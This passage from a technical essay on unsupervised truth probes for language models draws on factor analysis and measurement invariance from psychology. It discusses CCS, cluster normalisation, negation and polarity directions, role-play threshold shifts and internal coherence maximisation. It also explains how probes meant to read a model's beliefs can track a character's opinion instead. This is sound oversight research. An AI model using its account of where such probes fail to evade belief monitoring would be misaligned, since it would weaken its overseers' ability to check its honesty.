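What would this approach do for a truth probe? Suppose the activations carry two independent features, each with a variance of 1. T is +1 if a text is true and −1 if it is false. A is +1 if the text agrees with Alice and −1 if it doesn't. A probe at an angle θ from truth reads the mixture

M = T cos θ + A sin θ

Both features reverse within every contrast pair, so M does too, and the consistency loss is zero at every angle. The variance is also 1 at every angle, so any of them could be the principal component.

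The kurtosis does depend on the angle. The average of M⁴ is cos⁴θ + 6cos²θ sin²θ + sin⁴θ. Subtracting 3, the value for a bell curve, gives the excess kurtosis:

−2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The table also gives the corrected confidence loss for a probe whose weights have length 3:

| Angle from truth | Variance | Excess kurtosis | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (truth) | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.002 |
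| 30° | 1 | −1.25 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 45° | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 60° | 1 | −1.25 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 90° (Alice) | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.002 |

A method that minimizes kurtosis recovers the two original features rather than mixtures of them. It cannot distinguish one feature from the other, because both have an excess kurtosis of −2. It also cannot determine their signs. Independent component analysis would therefore reduce a continuous range of directions to two candidates, and the researcher would need other evidence to choose between them.

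The confidence loss has a similar effect in this example. It is lowest on the two axes, because a mixture gives scores near zero to texts on which truth and Alice disagree. A run would move towards whichever axis it starts closer to, truth or Alice. With equally salient features, about half the runs would end at each. This may be why almost half of the CCS probes in Farquhar and colleagues' company experiment gave Alice's answers. Half of the texts in that experiment were about companies, so her answers were independent of the truth, as in the example. This explanation is an inference from two idealized features, and real activations contain noise and features of unequal strength.

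Varimax would do badly here if applied to the scores. With the variance fixed, it maximizes fourth powers, so it would choose 45°, where the excess kurtosis is highest. Rohe and Zeng's theorem does not apply because a balanced ±1 feature has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) mentions using kurtosis to detect data with two peaks, which is the relevant use for truth.

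A two-valued feature has a kurtosis above 3 only if one of its values occurs in fewer than about 21% of texts. Exactly half of the texts in contrast pairs are true, so there is no special reason to expect methods that look for rarely active features to find truth in them. Laurito and colleagues suggest studying how probes behave with dictionary learning, which typically describes each activation by a few active features out of a very large set. Whether favoring rarely active features helps to find truth in contrast pairs would need to be tested.

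The assumption of independence is harder to defend than the assumption of a linear mixture. Suppose truth and popular opinion agree on 95% of texts. Their difference is then zero for most texts and has an excess kurtosis of 17. A method that maximizes the absolute value of excess kurtosis would return this difference as one factor and a blend of truth and opinion as another. That could be useful, because the difference marks the statements on which a researcher wants to compare the two. A method that minimizes kurtosis would still select truth or opinion over the blend, but a little noise could hide the gap, since truth and opinion each have an excess kurtosis of −2 and the blend has one of −1.95.

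### What no method can do without assumptions

Independence is not enough if the features can be mixed in nonlinear ways, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) show in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The paper proves that learning a disentangled representation, in which each number corresponds to one underlying factor, is impossible without labels unless one makes assumptions about both the models and the data.

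The theorem concerns two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. One can transform them into new factors with the same distribution, so that changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones. Both sets produce exactly the same data. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a representation that is disentangled for one set must therefore be entangled for the other, and that the data give no reason to prefer either.

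Independent component analysis is consistent with the theorem because it assumes a linear mixture, which rules out the nonlinear transformations that the theorem uses for non-normal factors.

Features that are exactly ±1 aren't continuous, but they raise a similar problem. T and A are independent and balanced, and so are T and the product T·A, which is +1 when Alice is right. A model could represent the truth and Alice's opinion, or the truth and whether she is right. Anyone who knows one pair can calculate the other, and the values in both pairs have the same frequencies. Both of these pairs include truth, but a model could equally represent Alice's opinion and whether she is right, without representing truth separately.

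*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer treatment of the theorem, adds that methods can still succeed in practice, because real data may have structure they can exploit. A method's assumptions then need to fit the data as well as narrow down the solutions. Truth probes assume that truth is the most salient feature that reverses within pairs. This assumption narrows down the solutions, and it seems to fit Amazon reviews and simple statements about cities, but not COPA.

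### Removing salient rivals

If salience leads a probe to the wrong feature, one remedy is to remove the competing features before training. Laurito and colleagues do this with cluster normalisation. For each question, they average the "yes" and "no" activations, which cancels any feature that flips sign between the two. They then group questions with similar averages. Within each group, they subtract the "yes" mean from the "yes" activations and the "no" mean from the "no" activations, and rescale the results. They then train the probe as usual.

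The "Banana" and "Shed" experiment shows why this can work. CCS had found the product of the label and the added word, which the usual subtraction doesn't remove. Within the "Banana" group, however, this product is the same for every text with the positive label, so subtracting that group's mean removes it. Truth remains because it still varies within the group.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments with random words and with Alice's stated opinion on Mistral-7B, using film reviews and 50 probes per setting. The figures are percentages of correct answers about the reviews:

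| Distraction and method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words, principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion, principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

CCS improves greatly but still does worse than the probe trained with labels. The researchers normalised the test data in the usual way, so the improvement comes from the direction itself and doesn't depend on sorting new questions into groups. They also found that Alice's opinion interfered with the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and on three models they could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies.

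Cluster normalisation probably would not have removed that rival. Among companies, Alice's answer is always the opposite of the truth. If companies form one group, her answers vary within it as much as the truth does, and subtracting the group's mean does not remove that variation. The method removes rivals that are constant within a group for a given label, but not those that give the opposite of the truth throughout a group.

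Subtracting each group's mean could also remove information about truth. Laurito and colleagues assume that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer, and say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. If the average showed whether a film review was favourable, for example, the method might put favourable reviews in one group and hostile ones in another. The positive label would then be right for every question in the first group, so subtracting that group's mean would erase the feature the researchers were looking for.

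Cluster normalisation made almost no difference when Laurito and colleagues varied the instructions in the prompt. On a dataset of claims that includes common misconceptions, CCS without normalisation was 66% accurate with a plain question and 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With normalisation, it was 65% and 76% accurate. They conclude that the method can remove distracting features but cannot separate a model's knowledge from a simulated character's knowledge.

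## Does one direction measure truth across wordings, topics and prompts?

A probe that measures truth correctly in one kind of text may fail in another. Psychologists face the same problem when they give one questionnaire to people in several countries, or to the same people at different times, so they test for measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if it relates to the thing measured in the same way in every group or on every occasion.

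### The levels of invariance

William Meredith published the standard definition in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate it for machine-learning researchers:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is a person's set of answers, ξ is the factor, g is the person's group and F is the distribution of the answers. People with the same level of the factor are equally likely to give each answer, whatever their group. For example, two equally sociable people from different countries should be equally likely to agree that they enjoy parties.

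For a probe, X is the activation, ξ is the model's belief, and g is the wording, topic or prompt. This translation is an inference from the definition. Sühr and colleagues apply the definition to questionnaires and benchmarks, where the test-taker is a whole model rather than a statement.

Psychologists rarely test the whole definition at once. They write the factor model separately for each group, as xⱼ = αⱼ + λⱼξ + εⱼ, and check which parts the groups share. The new term αⱼ is the intercept, the average score on test j among people whose factor score is zero. Each level in the table adds a condition to the one above it:

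| Level | What must be equal in psychology | What must be equal for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Number of factors, and which tests measure them | Number of dimensions that truth takes up |
| Metric | Loadings | Direction |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Threshold between true and false |
| Strict | Variance of the leftovers | Noise around each score |

According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, researchers cannot compare scores between groups whose factor structures differ. If the loadings are also equal, a one-unit increase in the factor means the same thing in every group. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that researchers can then compare how the factor relates to other variables. To compare the groups' averages, they also need equal intercepts.

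Real questionnaires often fail at the third level. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* followed a panel for six months and found stable loadings on a scale of negative feelings. But the intercept for "scared" fell from 2.51 to 2.14, and the intercept for "distressed" fell from 2.60 to 2.28. People whose negative feelings had not changed would therefore have reported less fear and distress. The researchers let these two intercepts vary and held the others equal, a compromise that psychologists call partial invariance.

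### When the direction holds but the threshold moves

The same thing can happen to a probe. Suppose a direction gives every true statement a score of 2 and every false one a score of −2, so the threshold lies at 0. A prompt that asks the model to play a character then adds 3 to every score:

| Prompt | True statements | False statements | AUROC | Accuracy with the threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
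| Plain | 2 | −2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Role-play | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays perfect even though the probe now classifies every statement as true. Researchers have found this kind of threshold shift in role-playing models, and reporting only AUROC would hide it.

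CCS is partly protected here because it compares the two texts of a pair. In the role-play example, the true text still scores 4 points more than the false one, so every answer stays correct. A prompt that added 5 to only the "yes" texts would do more harm, because when the right answer was no, the "yes" text would score 3 and the "no" text 2. Subtracting new means computed under that prompt would fix this, provided the researcher has a batch of questions for it.

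One could also use partial invariance. If the direction is the same under both prompts, a few statements already known to be true or false are enough to find the new threshold. In the example, these statements score 5 and 1, so the threshold is the midpoint, 3. This assumes the prompt shifts the scores of difficult statements by as much as those of the easy statements used to set the threshold.

Even a shared direction and threshold do not give equal scores equal meaning. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that the expected factor score of someone with a given test score is

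κ(1 − ω) + ωC

where κ is the average factor score in the person's group, C is the test score converted to the factor's scale, and ω is the squared correlation between test and factor. Apply this to a probe that scores two statements at C = 2, one about geography and one about medicine. If both subjects have an average belief of 0, but ω is 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for medicine, the expected beliefs are 1.8 and 1.0. If the medical statements are also mostly false, with an average of −1, the second figure falls to 0.5. Researchers usually test probes on balanced sets of true and false statements, which hides the effect of the average. Sočan adds that the differences can be small if ω is high and similar in both groups.

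### How a researcher could test a probe

A test of all four levels could start with a few hundred simple facts that the model clearly knows. The researcher writes true and false versions of each fact, with and without a negation, and presents them under several prompts. All versions of a fact must go in the same set, training or test, or the probe could score well by recognising a fact from training.

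In each group, the researcher subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. If truth has a single direction, these differences should all be multiples of one vector, apart from sampling error. The researcher then trains a probe on one group and measures its AUROC on the others without retraining. Next, the researcher measures accuracy on those groups using the threshold and sign from the first, and compares how widely the scores spread around their averages.

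Comparing the weights of two probes is a poorer test, because the best weights depend on the noise as well as the loadings. Suppose truth has equal loadings on two coordinates with independent noise. The noise variances are 1 and 9 under one prompt, and 9 and 1 under another. The best linear predictor weights each coordinate by its loading divided by its noise variance, so the weights are proportional to (9, 1) under the first prompt and (1, 9) under the second. The cosine between them is only 0.22, even though the loadings are the same. Two probes can therefore have low similarity when invariance fails only at the strict level.

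These steps need labels, but as with choosing a probe's sign, labels for easy facts are enough.

### Why reverse-worded questions form their own factor

Negation is the hardest common test for a truth probe, and psychologists have long had trouble with it too. The Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, one of the most widely used measures of self-esteem, has five positively worded and five negatively worded items. Morris Rosenberg designed it to measure one thing, but according to *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales*, some early researchers found two factors, one for each kind of wording, which later authors gave names such as "self-confidence" and "self-deprecation".

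A second factor can appear even if self-esteem is the only trait involved. Suppose every item has a loading of 0.7, so that every pair correlates at 0.49 once the negative items are reverse-scored. If 10% of people overlook the negations and give the opposite answer to each negative item, two negative items still correlate at 0.49, because the same people reverse both. But the correlation between a positive and a negative item falls to 0.9 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.39. The items then form two clusters, and a single factor can't explain the correlations. *More than just noise* describes simulations in which 10% of respondents answered reversed items carelessly and the standard test rejected a correct one-factor model.

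Carelessness is probably only part of the explanation. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for test developers, warns that a negated item is not the exact opposite of the original. Someone with mixed feelings can disagree with both "I am proud of my work" and "I am not proud of my work".

Psychologists often deal with wording effects by adding separate factors for positively and negatively worded items. According to *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error*, they rarely report how large the effects are.

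Adding a wording factor to the model can improve its fit without correcting anyone's score. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* reports this from simulations in which 40% of respondents answered some negative items the wrong way round. The psychologist doesn't know which respondents did this. A researcher with a truth probe has an advantage here because they can see which statements contain "not".

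### What negation does to a truth probe

In 2023 the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b using labelled affirmative statements about subjects such as animals and companies. The probes did well on other affirmative statements. On negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of six probes did worse than chance. They did little better when the training data also included 550 labelled negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the test statements.

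Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained such failures in 2024 by proposing that truth takes up two dimensions. Along the general truth direction, true statements score high and false ones low, with or without a negation. Along the polarity direction, this order holds for affirmative statements and reverses for negated ones:

| Statement | True? | General truth direction | Polarity direction |
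|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | −1 | +1 |

A probe trained only on the first two rows could learn either column. If it learns the second, it gets every negated statement wrong. That column, the polarity direction, records whether a statement would be true without the "not", or perhaps just whether Paris and France belong together. Its name can mislead, because it doesn't record whether the statement contains "not".

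Vicidomini measured both directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, the polarity direction accounts for about 71% of their squared length and the general direction for 29%.

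This matters for methods that don't use labels. Vicidomini paired each true statement with a false one of the same polarity, mixed the two polarities, and took the leading direction of the differences. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general one. If G and P are the general and polarity parts of truth, the difference within an affirmative pair is proportional to G + P, and the difference within a negated pair is proportional to G − P. Both parts appear in every pair, so the method returns the longer one, which in this model is P.

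Pairing each statement with its own negation should have the opposite effect. "Paris is in France" gives G + P and "Paris is not in France" gives −G + P, so only G changes sign, and the consistency loss of CCS rules out the polarity direction. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on pairs of this kind, its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, despite losses as low as 0.002. The polarity direction cannot explain that failure. CCS had probably found one of the many irrelevant directions that fit the pairs, since the datasets were small and each LLaMA 30b activation has 6,656 numbers.

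### The polarity direction fades in later layers

Two dimensions may be needed only in some of a model's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained labelled probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other sentences of that form. But from layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning it ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

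Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had done their analysis, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

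One plausible reading is that the early layers retrieve the fact that Paris is in France, and later layers apply the "not". The variance figures are consistent with this reading but don't test it. They do show that the probe's invariance to negation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe is not invariant at layer 7 but mostly is in the later layers. In Vicidomini's smaller model, the polarity direction still dominated at layer 15, about halfway through.

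### A version of CCS that checks polarity

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained CCS in the usual way and then checked whether its outputs stay consistent when polarity changes. They used 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Each item pairs a socially harmful statement with a harmless counterpart, and in one dataset the two always differ by a "not". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four texts and four probe outputs per item.

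The first of the two measures, the contradiction index, multiplies the probe's outputs for the two "Yes" texts, does the same for the two "No" texts, and adds the results. Suppose the probe gives 0.92 to "Yes" after the harmless statement and 0.14 to "Yes" after the harmful one, with 0.08 and 0.86 for "No". The index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20. If the probe instead gave high outputs to "Yes" after both statements, 0.85 and 0.88, and gave 0.15 and 0.12 to "No", the index would be 0.77. The second measure, polar consistency, checks whether a "Yes" to one statement goes with a "No" to the other.

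As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. Switching from negated pairs to pairs with freely reworded opposites changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The scores therefore depend more on the meaning of "not" than on the exact form of the sentences, at least in the layers they included, where accuracy was 62.5% or higher.

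A low contradiction index does not guarantee a sensible probe. In one of Sadiekh and colleagues' invented examples, a probe outputs 0 and 0.63 for one statement and 0.07 and 0.21 for the other. Its index is 0.13, lower than the 0.17 they give for a well-behaved probe. A probe that returned 0 for everything would get the best possible index, 0. The experiments also use harmful and harmless statements, so a probe for what is polite to say could pass them as easily as a probe for what is true.

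### Topics, difficulty and instructions

Probes often transfer well between topics when the statements are simple. One researcher trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, some with labels and some without, and tested each on 18 datasets, from news topics to comparisons of numbers. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy that training on the new dataset would have given. For most datasets, the evaluation measured only how often the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one, so it did not test the threshold.

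A single direction can also fit poorly when the data mix different kinds of fact. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, Vicidomini's method had an AUROC of 0.938, against 0.989 for a probe trained with labels. When he mixed a dataset of obscure facts with one of common misconceptions, the AUROCs fell to 0.638 and 0.841, and the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.20. On the obscure facts alone the gap was only 0.06, so difficulty explains little of the increase, and the best direction seems to vary with the kind of fact.

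Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of a task while keeping its subject the same. Their probes judged whether sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list, were true. With two cities, a probe could succeed without counting, and probes trained on simple facts still transferred well. With five cities, a probe trained on such lists had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on the two-city version had only 0.57. The activations still carried the answer, but in a direction that training on the easier task didn't find, which in psychological terms is a change in loadings.

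Harder arithmetic caused a different kind of failure. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, transferred well to facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. They did much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still on sums with three. Under one prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on new examples. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have computed whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 by the time it reaches the full stop, so its activations there may not represent whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's answers. The harder statements in their data are also longer, and length alone could affect the probes.

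Instructions also changed the probes. The researchers compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of probes were almost orthogonal, while probes trained under differently worded instructions pointed in similar directions. The last character the probe read also changed, from a full stop to a colon, but a control with a full stop in both prompts gave consistent results.

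Near-orthogonal weights did not always prevent transfer. For simple facts and their negations, moving the probe to the instructed prompt caused sharp drops only at certain layers. For the counting tasks, the drops were consistently large, even though the weights were more alike in the last layers. This mismatch fits the earlier calculation, in which noise alone reduced the cosine between two probes to 0.22. Transfer is more informative than weight similarity, and the instructions improved it in some cases. For example, under instructed prompts, probes trained on one-operation sums reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the simple facts.

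These scores are all AUROCs, so a threshold shift like the one in the role-play example could have gone unnoticed. The four models tested have 2 to 9 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

### Are true and false opposite ends of one direction?

CCS assumes that a model represents falsehood as the reverse of truth. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested this on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added a third kind about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They then trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else, and another to do the same for false statements.

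If truth and falsehood were exact opposites, the two directions would have a cosine of −1 and would span a single dimension, giving the pair an effective rank of about 1. The effective rank was 1.93 for Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's new method and 1.73 for a standard one. They conclude that models encode true and false as related concepts rather than opposites.

The measurement does not establish that conclusion, because the third class affects both directions. Suppose truth lies on a single axis and a second axis shows whether the model recognises the names. True statements are then at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1), and statements about invented cities at (0, −1). The boundary that separates the true statements with the widest margin has direction (2, 1), and the one for false statements has direction (−2, 1). Their cosine is −0.6 rather than −1, even though true and false are exact opposites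 on the first axis, because both probes also need the second axis to exclude the invented cities.

The third class is still a problem for CCS. A model that has no information about Staakess should not favour either answer. A faithful probe would therefore return about 0.5 for both texts, but the confidence loss penalises those outputs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that ordinary two-way probes, even with an option to abstain, often confidently classified invented statements as true or false.

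### Training a probe to ignore the wording

Researchers could also build invariance into the training. In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed a method called VINC-S, which rewards a direction for giving similar scores to paraphrases. It looks for the direction w of length one that makes

wᵀ(αA_conf + βA_inv + γA_cons + σA_sup)w

as large as possible. The four matrices reward high variance, similar scores for paraphrases, opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and separation of a few labelled examples. The researcher chooses the weights α, β, γ and σ. As with Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem, a computer can find the best direction without a random start.

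The paraphrase term subtracts the variance of the scores across wordings of the same proposition. If three wordings score 1, 1 and 1, it subtracts nothing; if they score 2, 0 and 1, it subtracts 0.67. The term can exclude some of the useless features in Farquhar and colleagues' theorems. For example, "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Is a cat a mammal?" has 13, so a probe that detects an even number of letters would score them differently.

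EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. It used the models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob, training probes on Alice's easy questions and testing them on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648. Subtracting the mean of the false statements from the mean of the true ones gave 0.630, and an equal mix of variance and negation consistency gave 0.611. The team judged that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and that the negation term made the results worse.

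Part of the reason may be that every method in the comparison averaged its scores over paraphrases before answering, which already cancels much of the noise from wording and leaves less for the new term to remove. The harder problem is that what Bob would say about an addition, like whether the addition is correct, doesn't depend on the phrasing.

### Is invariance too strict a standard?

Some psychologists think their field takes these tests too seriously. The subtitle of *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) calls measurement invariance "rarely appropriate" for comparative research in psychology. Critics often complain that hardly any questionnaire passes in full, especially in studies of many countries. They also argue that comparisons can make sense without invariance. A drug's average effect is meaningful even if the drug helps men more than women. By the same reasoning, a question that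 works differently in Poland and Germany need not invalidate a comparison of the two countries' averages on the whole questionnaire.

These critics also object to partial invariance. If researchers release different items for different countries, the comparison of Poland with Germany may rest on different questions from the comparison of Poland with Austria. The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues add that invariance tests tend to reject the concepts on which countries differ most. They prefer to check whether national scores correlate with other national characteristics in the expected way.

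Defenders reply that this check assumes the scores are comparable. If a question means something different in each country, those differences in meaning could produce a correlation between countries. Sühr and colleagues also treat invariance as necessary for comparing groups. They write that when it fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

How much invariance a probe needs depends on its use. Ranking answers to one question under one prompt requires no invariance across prompts, but testing whether a model asserts more falsehoods in one setting than in another requires the same threshold in both. The critics' case is weakest for the use that first motivated these probes, judging statements that people can't check. A questionnaire's users can at least see how it behaves in each country they compare, but a probe's users have no labels for the difficult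 statements. Much of the reason to trust the probe on those statements is therefore its success across the groups that do have labels.

### What passing and failing mean

When a probe fails a test, the two main explanations are that it learned something narrower than truth or that the model represents several notions of truth for different kinds of text. The counting task shows that the information can be present even when the old direction misses it, but this is consistent with both explanations.

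Training a probe on more varied data doesn't show whether the model has one general truth direction. Suppose a model represents the truth of geographical statements on one coordinate and of medical statements on another, and each coordinate is zero for the other subject. A probe that adds the two coordinates classifies statements on both subjects perfectly, even though the model has no common representation of truth. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes transferred better after training on more than 40 datasets. Those probes may have found a general truth direction or added up many local ones.

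Passing is limited evidence, because invariance can hold with respect to more than one factor. If the model's belief and its estimate of a character's opinion agree on every statement in the test, grouping the statements by either one gives the same groups. The distributions in Meredith's definition are then the same for both factors, and a probe for the character's opinion passes at all four levels.

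A test can therefore exclude only rivals that behave differently from truth in at least one of its groups. Negation separates truth from one important rival, the likelihood of a sentence as ordinary text. In a widely used set of negated sentences about cities, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.63 in Llama-2-70B, so a probe for likely text should do badly there, but truth probes often did well. Negation can't separate truth from popular opinion, because people who accept a statement generally reject its negation, in any wording and under any prompt.

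## Do more statements or stricter coherence settle the matter?

A probe that tracks popular opinion rather than truth can pass every test of invariance, so researchers might hope to rule out such probes with more data or stricter rules. Psychologists have studied the effect of more data in detail, building on Piaggio's and Guttman's finding that factor indeterminacy vanishes as the number of suitable tests approaches infinity.

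### Adding tests without limit

If each test has a loading of 0.5, the minimum correlation between two sets of factor scores is 0.82 with 30 tests, 0.98 with 300, and 0.998 with 3,000.

Peeters proves that this happens in any identified factor model that meets three main conditions. The number of factors must stay finite. Each factor must be measured by a fixed share of the tests as the number of tests grows without limit. The loadings of the tests that measure a factor must not shrink towards zero relative to the leftovers. The loadings can all be weak, as long as there are enough of them, and the scores needn't follow bell curves. Any finite number of tests still leaves some indeterminacy.

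The condition on the loadings matters because S, the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over all the tests, can stay small no matter how many tests there are. If the terms were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, S would never reach 1, and ρ² would stay below 0.5 however many tests a psychologist added.

The factors must also be distinct. Mulaik (1981), in *A Note on Sufficient Conditions that a Common Factor will be Determinate*, proves that an unlimited number of variables can determine a factor under conditions that keep it distinct from the others. If the factors are not distinct, extra variables hardly help, as in the earlier example where belief and a second feature entered every coordinate in the same proportion.

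### The same three tests, extended in two ways

An infinite series of tests determines only one factor, but a psychologist starts with a few tests and has to decide which others to add. Mulaik and McDonald point out in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy* (1978) that different infinite series can fit the same starting tests and determine different factors for them.

In the example with three tests that have loadings of 0.5, sets A and B, the two sets of factor scores built from the coin tosses, both fit the tests exactly and are uncorrelated with each other. Suppose a psychologist writes new tests that each measure 0.5 times set A plus an independent leftover. The new tests correlate at 0.25 with one another. They also correlate at 0.25 with each original test, because set A has a covariance of 0.5 with each of the originals. One factor therefore fits all the tests,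 and as their number grows, they determine set A.

A second psychologist can do the same with set B. The correlations are identical, one factor again fits perfectly, and the growing series determines set B. The first psychologist concludes that Ann is much more able than Ben, and the second concludes the reverse.

Neither psychologist could discover the disagreement from their own data. If they pooled their tests, they would find that the first psychologist's new tests don't correlate with the second's, so a single factor no longer fits all the tests. But the pooled data wouldn't show which factor the original three tests measured.

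In *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, McDonald (2003) holds that an infinite domain of items defines an attribute uniquely. This is compatible with the 1978 result, as long as researchers define the domain before collecting the data. Peeters similarly warns that factor analysis of an arbitrary collection of items will not reveal usable or determinate factors, so researchers should start with some idea of what they are measuring and choose the variables accordingly.

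### What a thousand more film reviews would fix

If the coordinates of an activation correspond to tests and the statements to people, adding statements doesn't reduce factor indeterminacy, because adding people doesn't. More statements make the estimated direction more precise. The choice of statements also affects which features vary, and therefore which direction the researcher is estimating. These applications to probes are inferences from the factor model.

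Suppose every film review comes with Alice's opinion, chosen at random. Within each contrast pair, the activations differ by 1 or −1 along the truth direction and by 2 or −2 along the direction for agreeing with Alice. Agreement with Alice then accounts for four times as much variance as truth, so the first principal component of the differences will be close to her direction. With 100 reviews, it is typically about 4 degrees away from her direction, and adding a thousand more reviews of the same kind reduces this to about 1 degree. With a thousand reviews that left out her opinion, the component would have been close to the truth direction instead, if nothing else varied more than truth.

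A researcher can leave Alice out because her opinion is written in the prompt, but a feature that nobody has noticed is much harder to exclude.

If the wordings are the tests, the problem is closer to the one Mulaik and McDonald describe. Someone who starts with "Are cats mammals?" could add wordings such as "Would most people say that cats are mammals?" or "Does the evidence show that cats are mammals?" On easy facts, both kinds should correlate about equally well with the original. The common factor would be popular opinion with enough wordings of the first kind, and something closer to truth with enough of the second.

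### Labels that predict one another

Consistency under negation leaves 2ⁿ ways to answer n questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) adds the requirement that a model should be able to predict each answer from all the others. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), uses a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text, to label a set of claims as true or false. This doesn't involve training a probe or reading activations. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

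ICM looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

Here P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels, the sum of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims). To calculate one term, the researchers show the model all the other claims with their labels, then claim xᵢ, and record the probability it assigns to label yᵢ. If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, the other examples should make each label easy to predict. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. The constant α, initially 50, sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

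The following invented numbers are for four claims that form two contradictory pairs. The formula counts each contradiction twice, once from each side.

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| All reversed | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| One pair correct, one reversed | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
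| "True" for every claim | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The last row wins because a constant label is very easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim, preferring unlabelled ones that are logically related to those already labelled. The search can also return to a labelled claim and correct it.
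3. Give the claim whichever label the model considers more probable in light of the current labels.
4. If two labels contradict each other, try every consistent way of labelling the pair and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the result if the total score has risen. If it has fallen by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and declines.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about 2% after a thousand steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search leave a poor set of labels that no single change would improve.

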